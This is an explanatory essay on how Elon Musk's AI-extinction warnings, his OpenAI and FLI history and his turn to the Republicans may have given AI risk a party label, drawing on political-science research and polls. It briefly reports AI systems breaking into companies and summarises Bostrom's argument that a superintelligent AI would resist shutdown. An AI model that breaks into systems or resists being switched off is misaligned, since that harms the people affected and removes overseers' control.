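# Elon Musk's warnings about AI extinction and their effect on party politics

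## How a messenger can give a warning a party label

Elon Musk runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he has publicly warned since 2014 that advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity. He funded early research on preventing that, helped found OpenAI, signed a 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development and backed a California safety bill in 2024. That same year he became Donald Trump's largest donor. He also started an AI company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and has since merged into SpaceX and taken a new name. That record might well change how people hear his warning. Some Americans may have come to see fear of AI as a Republican idea, and others may have decided that it is a sales pitch.

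### The claim and the people who make it

Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most mental work. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give such systems the goals their makers intend. A system that was cleverer than people and had different goals could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. "AI extinction risk" is short for the claim that either could happen.

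Musk is one of many people who warn that AI could cause human extinction, and far from the most expert. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, as did two co-founders of xAI. The warning made front-page news again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced. Paul Christiano, a veteran AI safety researcher, then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control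 very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within ten years was not unreasonable, though he thought the risk very hard to estimate, as 董 reported in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*.

Later that month, more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, published a paper on AI systems that automate AI research. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that the researchers named loss of control as one of three main risks, with human extinction as the most extreme outcome. Worry is also common among less prominent researchers. In a survey that Sandle (2026) described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or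 stopping work on the most capable models.

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, dissented in 2024, writing that the field first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat", a remark Axios quoted in *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*. That position is harder to defend now that AI writes over 80% of Anthropic's approved code, according to company figures in Stan's article. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, has a more current objection. He blames the summer's AI break-ins on weak containment and sees no drive towards autonomy in the systems themselves, 董 reported.

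A voter can hear the same claim from a Nobel laureate, a lab employee or Elon Musk. Each is a messenger, meaning a person or organization that the public hears a claim from.

### Why people borrow opinions

Hardly anyone can check an argument about AI extinction themselves, so most people look at who supports it, as they do with tax law or monetary policy. Political scientists call information about who holds a view a source cue. When enough cues point to the same party, the public comes to see the issue or position as belonging to that party, which is called partisan coding. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes relying on these cues as close to instinctive, and most tempting when the science is far beyond what ordinary people can follow.

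The standard account of how this works comes from the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller started from the fact that people differ enormously in how much attention they pay to politics. His Receive-Accept-Sample model is named after its three steps. People first have to receive a message, and attentive people receive more of them. They then accept it unless they notice that it clashes with their existing loyalties. When a pollster calls, they answer by sampling whatever considerations come to mind, which are most easily recent ones, rather than by recalling a stored opinion.

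The second step matters most for Musk. According to the teaching summary *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist a message only if they know enough to see that it conflicts with their side. A Democrat who hears that Musk thinks AI could kill everyone will count his support for Trump against the idea only if she knows about it. Otherwise, she will treat the warning like any other. The voter most likely to see the warning as partisan therefore knows little about AI, so she relies on political cues, and knows a lot about politics, so she can recognize them.

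The model can also cover a businessman. Zaller had party leaders mainly in mind, but twenty years after the book, his essay *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012) named the singer Bono and the radio host Rush Limbaugh as people whose cues could count. The same essay illustrates the pattern with opinion on the budget deficit. In 2007, when George W. Bush was running a deficit, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it very important. By 2011, when Barack Obama was running one, Republicans were more likely to say so. In both years the gap was widest among the best-informed.

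As well as following figures they trust, people react against those they dislike. Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, argued that people sort themselves and others into in-groups and out-groups, so a leader's endorsement can pull his own party towards a policy or push the other party away from it. He tested the idea in survey experiments during the 2008 presidential race, with John McCain and Barack Obama as the endorsers. Writing for a wider audience, Nicholson (2014) traced such opposition to dislike of the other side's leaders. *Affect or Ideology*, a working paper, similarly concludes that how strongly people react against the other party's cues depends on how much they dislike that party, and that their own ideology makes little difference. This is relevant to Musk because people can detest him without disagreeing with him about AI.

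Researchers still disagree about how strong these effects are. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026) describes the results of tests of the "mental shortcut" explanation as mixed. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) found that a good argument can still persuade people whose own leader disagrees with it. Zaller came to think he had overstated his case. Politicians choose their cues partly by guessing what voters already want, so a leader who seems to steer opinion may be following it. Some opinions barely respond to leaders at all.

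### Climate change as a precedent

Climate change is one issue that picked up a party label. Republicans have grown much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. The familiar explanation is a misinformation campaign by industry and conservative groups. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) proposed another, that Republicans were recoiling from Democrats. They measured scepticism using nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014, and used software to count party cues in news coverage over the same years. Changes in scepticism were associated with cues from party elites, above all Democrats. According to Big Think, the cues came before the shifts in opinion, and shifts in opinion did not predict later cues. An experiment on about 3,000 Americans also supported the paper's explanation.

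If cues from party leaders shaped opinion on climate change, Democrats who spoke up for the science helped turn Republicans against it. The fear is that Musk's warnings about AI will turn Democrats away in the same way. But Musk is a much weaker party cue. The climate cues came from a party's leading figures over decades, while he is one man who has never held elected office and came late to his party.

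Not every scientific question goes this way. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives but was unrelated to their rejection of evolution. Views on evolution seem to come from sources that politicians don't influence. Fear of AI could resemble either case. If it comes from worry about work or a gut dislike of thinking machines, Musk's politics may hardly affect it.

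### Two rights that disagree about AI

A position is right-coded when the public sees it as belonging to the political right, whatever its content. The term is hard to apply to AI because the American right contains two camps that want nearly opposite things.

The tech right consists of technology founders and investors allied with Trump, most of whom want fast development and light regulation. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups fighting over AI policy, they believe that AI means abundance, that regulation protects incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave $25 million each to the camp's main political fund. The president of OpenAI and his wife gave another $25 million, so the label describes a set of policies better than it describes a group of conservatives.

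The populist right consists of Trump-aligned politicians and broadcasters who distrust large technology companies and often want AI restrained. Its best-known member is Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who is now a broadcaster. The populist right clashed with the tech right in 2025 over a plan to stop states from passing their own AI laws. Bannon and the Republicans Marjorie Taylor Greene, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed the plan, as did the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. In an earlier edition of the guide, Gage described relations between the tech right and Trump's base as "open war".

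In September 2026 the investor Joe Lonsdale and the writer Joe Allen debated AI at a conservative forum in Dallas, where Allen told a crowd worried about immigration that data centres were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants". Smith (2026) headlined his report *AI loses a Dallas debate*. Six days later Bannon followed Sanders onto a Washington stage to demand limits on AI, at an event organised by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that received Musk's first safety donation and later published the pause letter. They disagreed about China, however. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders wanted a treaty with China and Bannon wanted to cut it off from American technology.

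Musk fits neither camp well. He has the money, the company and the friends of the tech right, but he gives a warning that most of them find absurd or inconvenient. "Safety" also means preventing extinction to one faction in Gage's guide, protecting children to Trump's populists, and a cover for regulatory capture to the tech right, so a Republican who tells a pollster that AI is unsafe may not be thinking of extinction.

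### Three ways Musk could matter

Musk could have changed opinion by leading his followers to take up the warning because it is his, or his opponents to drop it for the same reason. His conduct could also have made the warning look insincere to everyone, because he says that AI may kill us all and yet builds it. *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison, 2021) supports the idea behind this last possibility. It found that a party has less influence over its own supporters when information implies that it took a position because interest groups lobbied for it. Musk's commercial interest in AI might similarly weaken his influence over his followers.

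Each possibility should produce a different pattern in surveys. The partisan gap in the table is the percentage of Republicans who express concern minus the percentage of Democrats who do so on the same question.

| If Musk's main effect is that... | Republican concern | Democratic concern | Partisan gap | Who should move most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| followers adopt the warning | rises | changes little | shifts towards Republicans | Republicans who like Musk and follow the news |
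| opponents reject the warning | changes little | falls | shifts towards Republicans | Democrats who dislike Musk and follow the news |
| the warning looks insincere | falls | falls | changes little | people in either party who know he builds AI |

The gap in concern between the parties isn't enough to distinguish adoption by Republicans from rejection by Democrats, because both change it in the same direction. The evidence also has to include the level of concern in each party. Timing helps as well. Adoption and rejection should both grow as Musk moves right, especially after he endorsed Trump in 2024, while suspicion of his motives should start in 2023, when he founded xAI.

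An unchanged gap is ambiguous too, because we would see the same gap if Musk made no difference. To find out whether people are suspicious of him or unaffected by him, researchers have to ask whether people trust him on AI, or run an experiment that attaches his name to the warning for only some participants. Even then, the suspicion may not be about Musk. Coxon, for example, felt the need to deny that the warning was marketing when he was talking about OpenAI and Anthropic.

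Other factors also affect how much each party worries about AI. AI systems have broken into real companies, and news like that can raise concern in both parties at once, so if Musk's warnings reduce concern, the effect might appear only as a slower rise. If concern about AI follows the same pattern as concern about the budget deficit, Democrats should have grown more worried once Trump was in charge of AI policy, whatever Musk did, and that would hide any drop in concern caused by Musk. Among Republicans, Bannon's listeners and Andreessen's admirers may be moving in opposite directions, in which case the party's average would show little change.

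Zaller also noted that some well-informed voters who cared about abortion switched parties and kept their opinion. If voters who strongly dislike Musk stop calling themselves Republicans, the party's average view of AI can shift even if nobody changes their mind about it. Only surveys that re-interview the same people can rule that out. Opinions picked up from a leader may also be weakly held. Zaller cites work by Gabriel Lenz, who found that partisans repeat the party line to pollsters but give it little weight when they vote.

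## 2014 to 2021: Musk's early warnings and donations

When Musk started warning about AI, he was not aligned with a political party. He donated to both Democrats and Republicans, and most critics of his warnings were computer scientists and technology executives. People who heard him talk about AI in 2014 or 2017 had little reason to think of him as a Republican, so these years are the baseline for what came later.

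### DeepMind, Bostrom and the quarrel with Larry Page

In 2012 Musk met Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, a London start-up trying to build general-purpose AI, and invested in the company. He told CNBC in June 2014 that he had done so to keep an eye on a technology he thought could turn out badly, not for the return. By then Google had bought DeepMind. Musk and another investor had tried to arrange a rival bid but failed, according to his biographer Walter Isaacson.

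Google worried Musk because of Larry Page, its co-founder and then a close friend of his. According to Musk, Page didn't think it would be terrible if machines one day replaced people, and called Musk a "speciesist" for favoring humans. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark, the physicist who runs FLI, described hearing them argue about it at a party in Napa Valley. Accounts of the argument give dates ranging from 2013 to 2015, and nearly all come from Musk's side.

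In the summer of 2014 Musk read *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that people might get only one chance to give the right goals to a machine much smarter than they are. He thinks almost any goal would give such a machine a reason to gather resources and stop anyone from switching it off, so even a goal that looks harmless could be fatal if the machine's makers specified it carelessly. Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

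Musk's most famous remark about AI came in October 2014, while he was taking questions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said, comparing AI developers to the man in the story who is sure his pentagram and holy water will work. He also guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat, and said he was increasingly inclined to support regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international. He kept repeating the call for regulation, although the demon remark got the headlines.

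In November 2014, Musk commented on the website Edge that he expected something seriously dangerous to happen with AI within five years, or ten at most. The comment soon disappeared. The ten years ended in late 2024, about a year and a half before AI systems began breaking into real companies.

### Ten million dollars for safety research

In January 2015 FLI, then less than a year old, held a conference on the future of AI, which Musk attended. FLI also published an open letter that called for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". DeepMind's founders and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. Musk, himself following a source cue, then committed $10 million. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*).

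FLI ran the grant programme and took applications from anywhere in the world. Most of the money was for technical research and the rest for related work in economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk that Musk advised. Nearly 300 teams applied. In July 2015 FLI chose 37 of them to share about $7 million over up to three years (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The grant-maker Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000, so Musk's part of the first round was a little under $6 million. FLI kept his other $4 million for whatever looked most promising later.

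Most of the projects dealt with more ordinary problems than Musk's warnings did. Three teams, including groups at Berkeley and Oxford, worked on AI systems that learn what people want from their behaviour. A related idea is now central to how companies train chatbots. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon studied how to make AI systems explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich, the president of the main American association of AI researchers, studied how a learning system could detect problems it wasn't equipped to handle. Benja Fallenstein's project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, was the closest to Bostrom's worry. The awards also included $136,000 for a study of human control over AI weapons and $1.5 million for a policy centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to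 save world from evil AI*.

In the July announcement, Tegmark said the *Terminator* films distracted from the real issues. Musk had brought up *Terminator* on CNBC the year before. Most of the public heard only from Musk, whose language was already far removed from the work of the researchers he funded.

FLI's tax filings don't name its donors, so they don't show whether Musk paid the full sum, but they do limit how much he could have given FLI each year. FLI took in only $2.1 million in total in 2015, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, so he can't have paid FLI the full sum that year. It received $12.8 million in contributions from 2015 to 2019. The gift fits within that total if he paid in instalments and provided most of FLI's income, or if some of the money went to researchers without passing through FLI's books. FLI held a second grant round in 2018, when it gave ten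 projects about $2 million from Musk and another donor.

Musk's private charity, the Musk Foundation, gave FLI another $4 million in 2021, according to tax data compiled by Intellispect. That was 2.5% of the foundation's grants for the year, which included $55 million for research and treatment of children's diseases and $54 million for carbon removal. The school district in Brownsville, Texas, got nearly $1 million more than FLI. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) noted that Musk had promised to help schools near his launch site there.

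FLI's contributions from all donors were $481,825 in 2020 and $21,898 in 2022, which leaves little room for other large gifts. Musk could have given smaller sums, or hidden ones in a year when FLI received more, through a donor-advised fund. This is an account at a charity, often one set up by a financial firm, that makes grants at the donor's suggestion and doesn't have to name the donor. Musk used such funds heavily. Quartz found that most of his foundation's large donations went to financial institutions that managed his philanthropy, and InfluenceWatch traced $37.8 million to a Vanguard fund in 2016 alone.

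If Musk paid the 2015 pledge in full, his publicly recorded support for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) comes to $14 million over seven years. That made him its most important early donor but a minor one after 2021. FLI took in $670 million that year, most of it from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. FLI's *Finances* calls Buterin its largest donor by far, credits Musk with the seed money for its first grants, and rules out donations from any company trying to build human-level AI, naming xAI as an example. Musk's early gifts were still used against the pause letter in 2023, when Reuters tied the letter to him in the headline *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

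### OpenAI, a counterweight to Google

Musk spent more on building AI than on making it safe. In 2015 he and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, planned a laboratory that could keep Google from having the most powerful AI to itself. The laboratory, OpenAI, opened that December as a nonprofit with the two men as co-chairs. Altman's plan required the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

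The strategy had an obvious weakness because adding a competitor speeds up a race. OpenAI also promised at first to share its work widely, and Bostrom told *Wired* in 2016 that if a button could do great harm, you would not want to give it to everyone. Musk answered that DeepMind was already winning. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI (2024) published, he told colleagues that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

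The founders first planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk told them that this would sound hopeless and that they should announce $1 billion, and he offered to cover whatever others didn't provide. By the company's count, he gave less than $45 million, while other donors gave more than $90 million. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that Musk testified to giving $38 million. That is under 4% of the announced sum. The billion was a joint pledge, and OpenAI had told the public that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. But OpenAI also says that Musk withheld funding in late 2017 while he was negotiating for control.

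By 2017 OpenAI's leaders thought they needed billions of dollars for computing power. They and Musk agreed that a nonprofit couldn't raise that much, so they began negotiating over a new for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive, with majority ownership and initial control of the board. His go-between, Shivon Zilis, reported that he sounded fairly firm on a stake of 50 to 60%. That September he registered a company for the purpose. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, objected that they had founded OpenAI partly to prevent an AI dictatorship, and that it made no sense to create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator.

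After the others refused his terms, Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. In early 2018 he forwarded an email suggesting that Tesla could serve as OpenAI's "cash cow" and called the idea exactly right. He thought that even with Tesla's support, the chance of matching Google was small. He left the board that February, and the public explanation was a conflict of interest with Tesla, which was developing AI for its cars. The conflict was real, since Tesla had hired the OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy the previous summer. But according to OpenAI, Musk also told his colleagues that they had zero chance of success and that he would build a competitor inside Tesla.

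OpenAI selected and released these emails to defend itself against a lawsuit from Musk, which a jury rejected in 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). His lawyers stressed that he wanted any new company to serve the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* responds with notes from a September 2017 call, in which Musk did ask for something "essentially philanthropic" and then added that they must "not lose moral high ground". The notes don't settle his motive. If Musk truly feared Google's AI, he might well have trusted only himself to build the alternative, but he would have made the same demands if he wanted to own it.

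Almost none of this was public at the time. In 2018 people heard only a short notice about Tesla, so any effect the quarrel had on Musk's reputation for sincerity came years later.

### A donor to both parties

Musk's political donations also showed little party preference. He had given to George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, and to the campaign committees of both parties. His companies depended on government contracts, loans and subsidies, so he had reason to stay friendly with whoever was in office. His foundation's grants were similarly mixed. InfluenceWatch lists small grants to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and to two groups that campaign against taxes and government waste. It also lists small grants to the Clinton Foundation, People for the American Way and the Transgender Law Center. Musk also gave about $6 million to the Sierra Club, an environmental group.

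Shortly before the 2016 election, Musk told CNBC that Trump didn't seem to have the right character for the presidency. He then joined two of Trump's business councils, which angered some Tesla customers, and argued that it was better to have a say in the discussions. On 1 June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, and Musk resigned from both councils the same day. "Climate change is real," he wrote. For a while, he was best known in politics for leaving Trump's councils over the climate.

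In 2018, reporters found that Musk had given $38,900 to a committee defending the Republican majority in the House. He replied that he was not a conservative but a registered independent and a moderate. He says he voted for Joe Biden in 2020, but he began to sound different that year. He called California's pandemic lockdown fascist, reopened Tesla's factory there in defiance of county orders, and told his followers to "take the red pill", a phrase the online right uses for waking up to liberal deception. He moved to Texas, and in 2021 he traded insults with Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders about taxes. An attentive Democrat could have started to dislike him by the end of 2021 because of his fights over lockdowns, unions and taxes, but he was saying less about AI by then.

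### The appeal to the governors

Musk made his most direct appeal to politicians on 15 July 2017, six weeks after he left Trump's councils, when he spoke to the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. He told the governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation in a way that car accidents, plane crashes and bad drugs never had. He argued that governments usually regulate an industry after people have died and the public has complained for years, and that with AI this would be too late. He also said that any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, so a regulator would have to slow them all at once.

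Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, gave the sharpest reply. He had spent his time in office getting rid of regulations, and he was surprised to hear a businessman ask for new ones before anyone knew what they should cover. Musk answered that the government should first learn what the companies were doing and then write rules. John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, was more impressed, telling NPR that you could have heard a pin drop and that it felt like being in the presence of Alexander Graham Bell. Brian Sandoval, the Republican governor of Nevada, had interviewed Musk on stage and treated him as an honoured guest.

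Two or three governors are too few to generalize from, but Ducey made the usual conservative complaint about regulation and would have made it to anyone. Hickenlooper's admiration didn't lead to a bill in Colorado. Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan in September 2018 that he had warned Obama, Congress and the governors, that nobody had listened, and that he had become more fatalistic.

### Who objected, and why

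Many AI researchers thought the danger was too distant to discuss. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Obama's White House largely agreed. Its October 2016 report on the future of AI concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", and Obama told *Wired* that he had asked his security staff to worry less about machines taking over and more about people hacking important systems. This objection has aged worst, because ten years later AI is proving famous theorems and breaking into companies.

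Others said that Musk didn't understand AI. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory, remarked in 2017 that the people who warned of AI as an existential threat generally didn't work in the field. He also asked what exactly Musk wanted to regulate. The first point was fair about Musk, but it didn't discredit the warning, since Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, shared the concern and advised FLI. The question about regulation was a better criticism, and Musk had only a partial answer, which was that government should first find out what needed regulating.

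Criticism from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, got the most attention. A week after the governors' meeting, he said in a live broadcast that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being negative and, in some ways, pretty irresponsible. He argued that AI would diagnose diseases and make cars safer, so slowing it down would mean more deaths. Musk replied that he had talked to Zuckerberg about AI and that Zuckerberg's understanding of it was limited, and neither man mentioned a political party.

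The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank backed by technology companies, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, including Musk and Stephen Hawking. It feared that such talk would frighten the public and reduce research funding. Andrew Ng, Mark Zuckerberg and the think tank's backers all had a commercial interest in keeping the public calm about AI, just as Musk had one in slowing Google.

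None of these objections used Musk's politics as a reason to doubt him, and officials from both parties turned him down. The Obama administration thought it was too early to act, and Ducey disliked regulation. If anything, the prominent critics leaned Democratic. Zuckerberg had publicly criticised Trump's immigration policy, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who later called Musk "exactly wrong" about AI, had helped Clinton's 2016 campaign. But Silicon Valley as a whole leaned Democratic, and several of the warning's supporters also came from there. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017) reported that in August 2017 Hassabis and the heads of nearly 100 other AI and robotics companies joined Musk in asking the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons. That letter was about warfare, which was an easier cause to support than a warning about extinction.

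## 2022 and 2023: the Twitter purchase, the pause letter and "woke AI"

In May 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Musk announced that he would vote Republican. So by the time AI became a common topic of conversation in the winter of 2022–23, the man best known for warning about it had recently taken a side in party politics.

### The move to the Republicans

In April 2022 Musk agreed to buy Twitter, the social network where politicians and journalists did much of their arguing. On 17 May he told the *All-In* podcast that Twitter had a "very far-left bias". He called himself a moderate who had "voted overwhelmingly for Democrats" but said he would vote for a Republican this time (Fortune, 2022). He repeated this on Twitter the next day, writing that the Democrats used to be mostly the party of kindness but had become the party of division and hate. McHale and Parker (2022),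 in *Elon Musk says he'll vote Republican*, treated the tweet as a change of party, though Musk had promised only a vote. His complaints were about Twitter's moderation and Joe Biden rather than AI. He thought Biden had snubbed Tesla and given General Motors the credit for electric cars.

Musk completed the purchase on 27 October for $44 billion. Eleven days later, on the eve of the midterm elections, he recommended a Republican Congress to "independent-minded voters", arguing that shared power restrains both parties. Reuters, in a report carried by CTV News, said no head of a major social media platform had explicitly endorsed an American party before. By then, according to Fortune (2022), Biden was complaining that Twitter spewed lies across the world. Later in November, Musk restored Trump's account.

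Echelon Insights, a Republican polling firm, asked likely voters about Musk several times in these months. The Dispatch's *Elon Musk Favorability Over Time By Party* (2025) collects the results. Four of the surveys were taken close to the main events.

| Interviews | What had just happened | Democrats: favourable / unfavourable | Independents: favourable / unfavourable | Republicans: favourable / unfavourable |
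|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 April 2022 | Musk had bid for Twitter | 31% / 37% | 43% / 31% | 63% / 11% |
| 20–23 May 2022 | He had said he would vote Republican | 24% / 51% | 46% / 36% | 64% / 13% |
| 24–26 October 2022 | He was about to complete the purchase | 27% / 50% | 45% / 33% | 55% / 20% |
| 23–25 January 2023 | He had owned Twitter for three months | 18% / 63% | 43% / 38% | 64% / 18% |

As Musk turned to the right, opinion of him changed mostly among Democrats. The share of Democrats with an unfavourable view of him rose by 14 points in the spring, held steady for five months and rose by another 13 after the Twitter purchase. The share with a *very* unfavourable view went from 12% to 41%. Republicans liked Musk about as much in April, before he declared his support for them, as they did the following January. Drucker's *Elon Musk, the GOP Base, and the Ties That Bind* reports that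 Republican insiders date his rise on the right to at least the Twitter purchase, but in these figures his gain among Republicans after October only restored what he had lost since the spring.

Each survey included roughly 400 Democrats, so chance alone could shift their figure by about eight points between surveys. Both Democratic jumps are bigger than that. The cause of the first jump is less certain, because between April and May Musk had also struck the Twitter deal and promised to restore Trump's account. In the May survey by Echelon Insights (2022), 44% of voters supported that promise and 46% opposed it.

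YouGov's polls don't fit a steady decline. In late May 2023, 40% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans told YouGov that they had a favourable view of Musk. His favourable rating among all adults had risen from 40% in December 2022 to 53%, and the improvement seemed to come more from Democrats than from Republicans. YouGov interviews all adults, while Echelon interviews likely voters and offers them a "no opinion" answer, so the levels aren't comparable. But in YouGov's polls, Democrats as a group were not turning further against Musk during the months when he signed the pause letter and appeared on Fox News.

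Trust is closer than liking to what makes someone an effective messenger. In the winter after the purchase, 53% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats trusted Musk at least somewhat to do what is right, according to *The COVID States Project# 97*, an academic survey report. It also found that the share of Democrats who used Twitter fell from 38% to 33%. Republicans, meanwhile, were warming to the platform. A quarter of them trusted it in December 2021 and 35% did in April 2023, about the same as Democrats by then, as Morning Consult's *Twitter Is Gaining Trust With Republicans, but Losing It With Democrats* (2023) showed. Musk published most of his warnings about AI on Twitter, so fewer Democrats were there to read them first-hand. (Economists later found that Tesla, too, began losing liberal customers after the purchase.)

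By January 2023 only 4% of Democrats had never heard of Musk. In terms of Zaller's model, nearly all of them could recognise the messenger and most disliked him, but they did not necessarily know what he thought about AI.

### What the pause letter asked for

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later, news broke of an open letter from FLI that called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every important developer. If the companies wouldn't agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduced this last demand in full.

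The letter asked only the handful of companies able to train a model larger than GPT-4 to pause, and it left existing products and most research alone. FLI wanted those companies to spend the time writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit, while governments set up regulators, tracked large concentrations of computing power and made developers liable for harm. The text reprinted in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* gave reasons ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization". It also said such decisions should not belong to "unelected tech leaders", although Musk, who signed it, was a tech leader himself.

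FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. More than 1,100 people had signed when the press first reported on it. They included Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Philosophers such as Seth Lazar and Huw Price also signed. Pranksters added some false names early on, so FLI had to tighten its checks. The total eventually passed 30,000. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

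Musk was one of thousands who signed the pause letter, and according to FLI he did not help write it, but press coverage emphasized him. Kahn (2023), in Fortune, named Musk and Wozniak before the researchers, and half a year later The Guardian (2023) still singled out the same two from the 30,000 signatories. People who read only the headlines learned that Musk wanted to pause AI without learning that Bengio did too.

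### What came of it

No company paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't yet training a successor to GPT-4, but he didn't commit to holding off. Max Tegmark told The Guardian that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, which he said were locked in a "race to the bottom". The Future of Life Institute conceded in its newsletter that the race had only intensified.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed a different sort of success. Its six-month press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), listed what had happened since March, including congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law. A year after the letter, Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) added Biden's executive order, which required developers to share safety test results with the government.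 Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) similarly concluded that the organisers had failed to secure a pause but had made it normal to voice deep fears about AI.

It is hard to say how much of that the letter caused. The EU had been drafting its law since 2021. ChatGPT had already frightened many people, Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction the same month. FLI also has an obvious interest in people believing that its letter started everything. But Axios is probably right that the letter made the subject acceptable to discuss. A politician who raised it in February 2023 risked sounding like a crank, and by the summer the Senate was holding hearings on it.

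### Three charges against Musk

The most damaging criticism of Musk's part in the letter was that he was setting up a competitor to OpenAI. On 17 February, five weeks before the date on the letter, he tweeted "What we need is TruthGPT" (reprinted in gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project*). He incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March. A halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while a new company with no model hired staff and bought chips.

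Tegmark found the accusation funny. He told Reuters that Musk had played no role in drafting the letter and that it wasn't about any one company. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds that, apart from the experts FLI consulted, signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. It also argues that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. FLI meant foreign countries, but the point also holds for a start-up, since xAI's first chatbot, released in November 2023, was still weaker than GPT-4. Musk had also been giving the same warning for nine years, starting long before it could have helped xAI.

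These answers help FLI's case more than Musk's. They show that he didn't design the letter to suit himself, but he could still have signed it because it suited him, and he didn't tell the public about his new company when he signed. The Center for AI Safety, among the groups most worried about extinction, also warned in its newsletter that a new Musk laboratory would probably increase competition and leave less time for safety. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, then became xAI's safety adviser on a salary of $1 a year. He told Time that the warning still stood, and that Musk had "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race".

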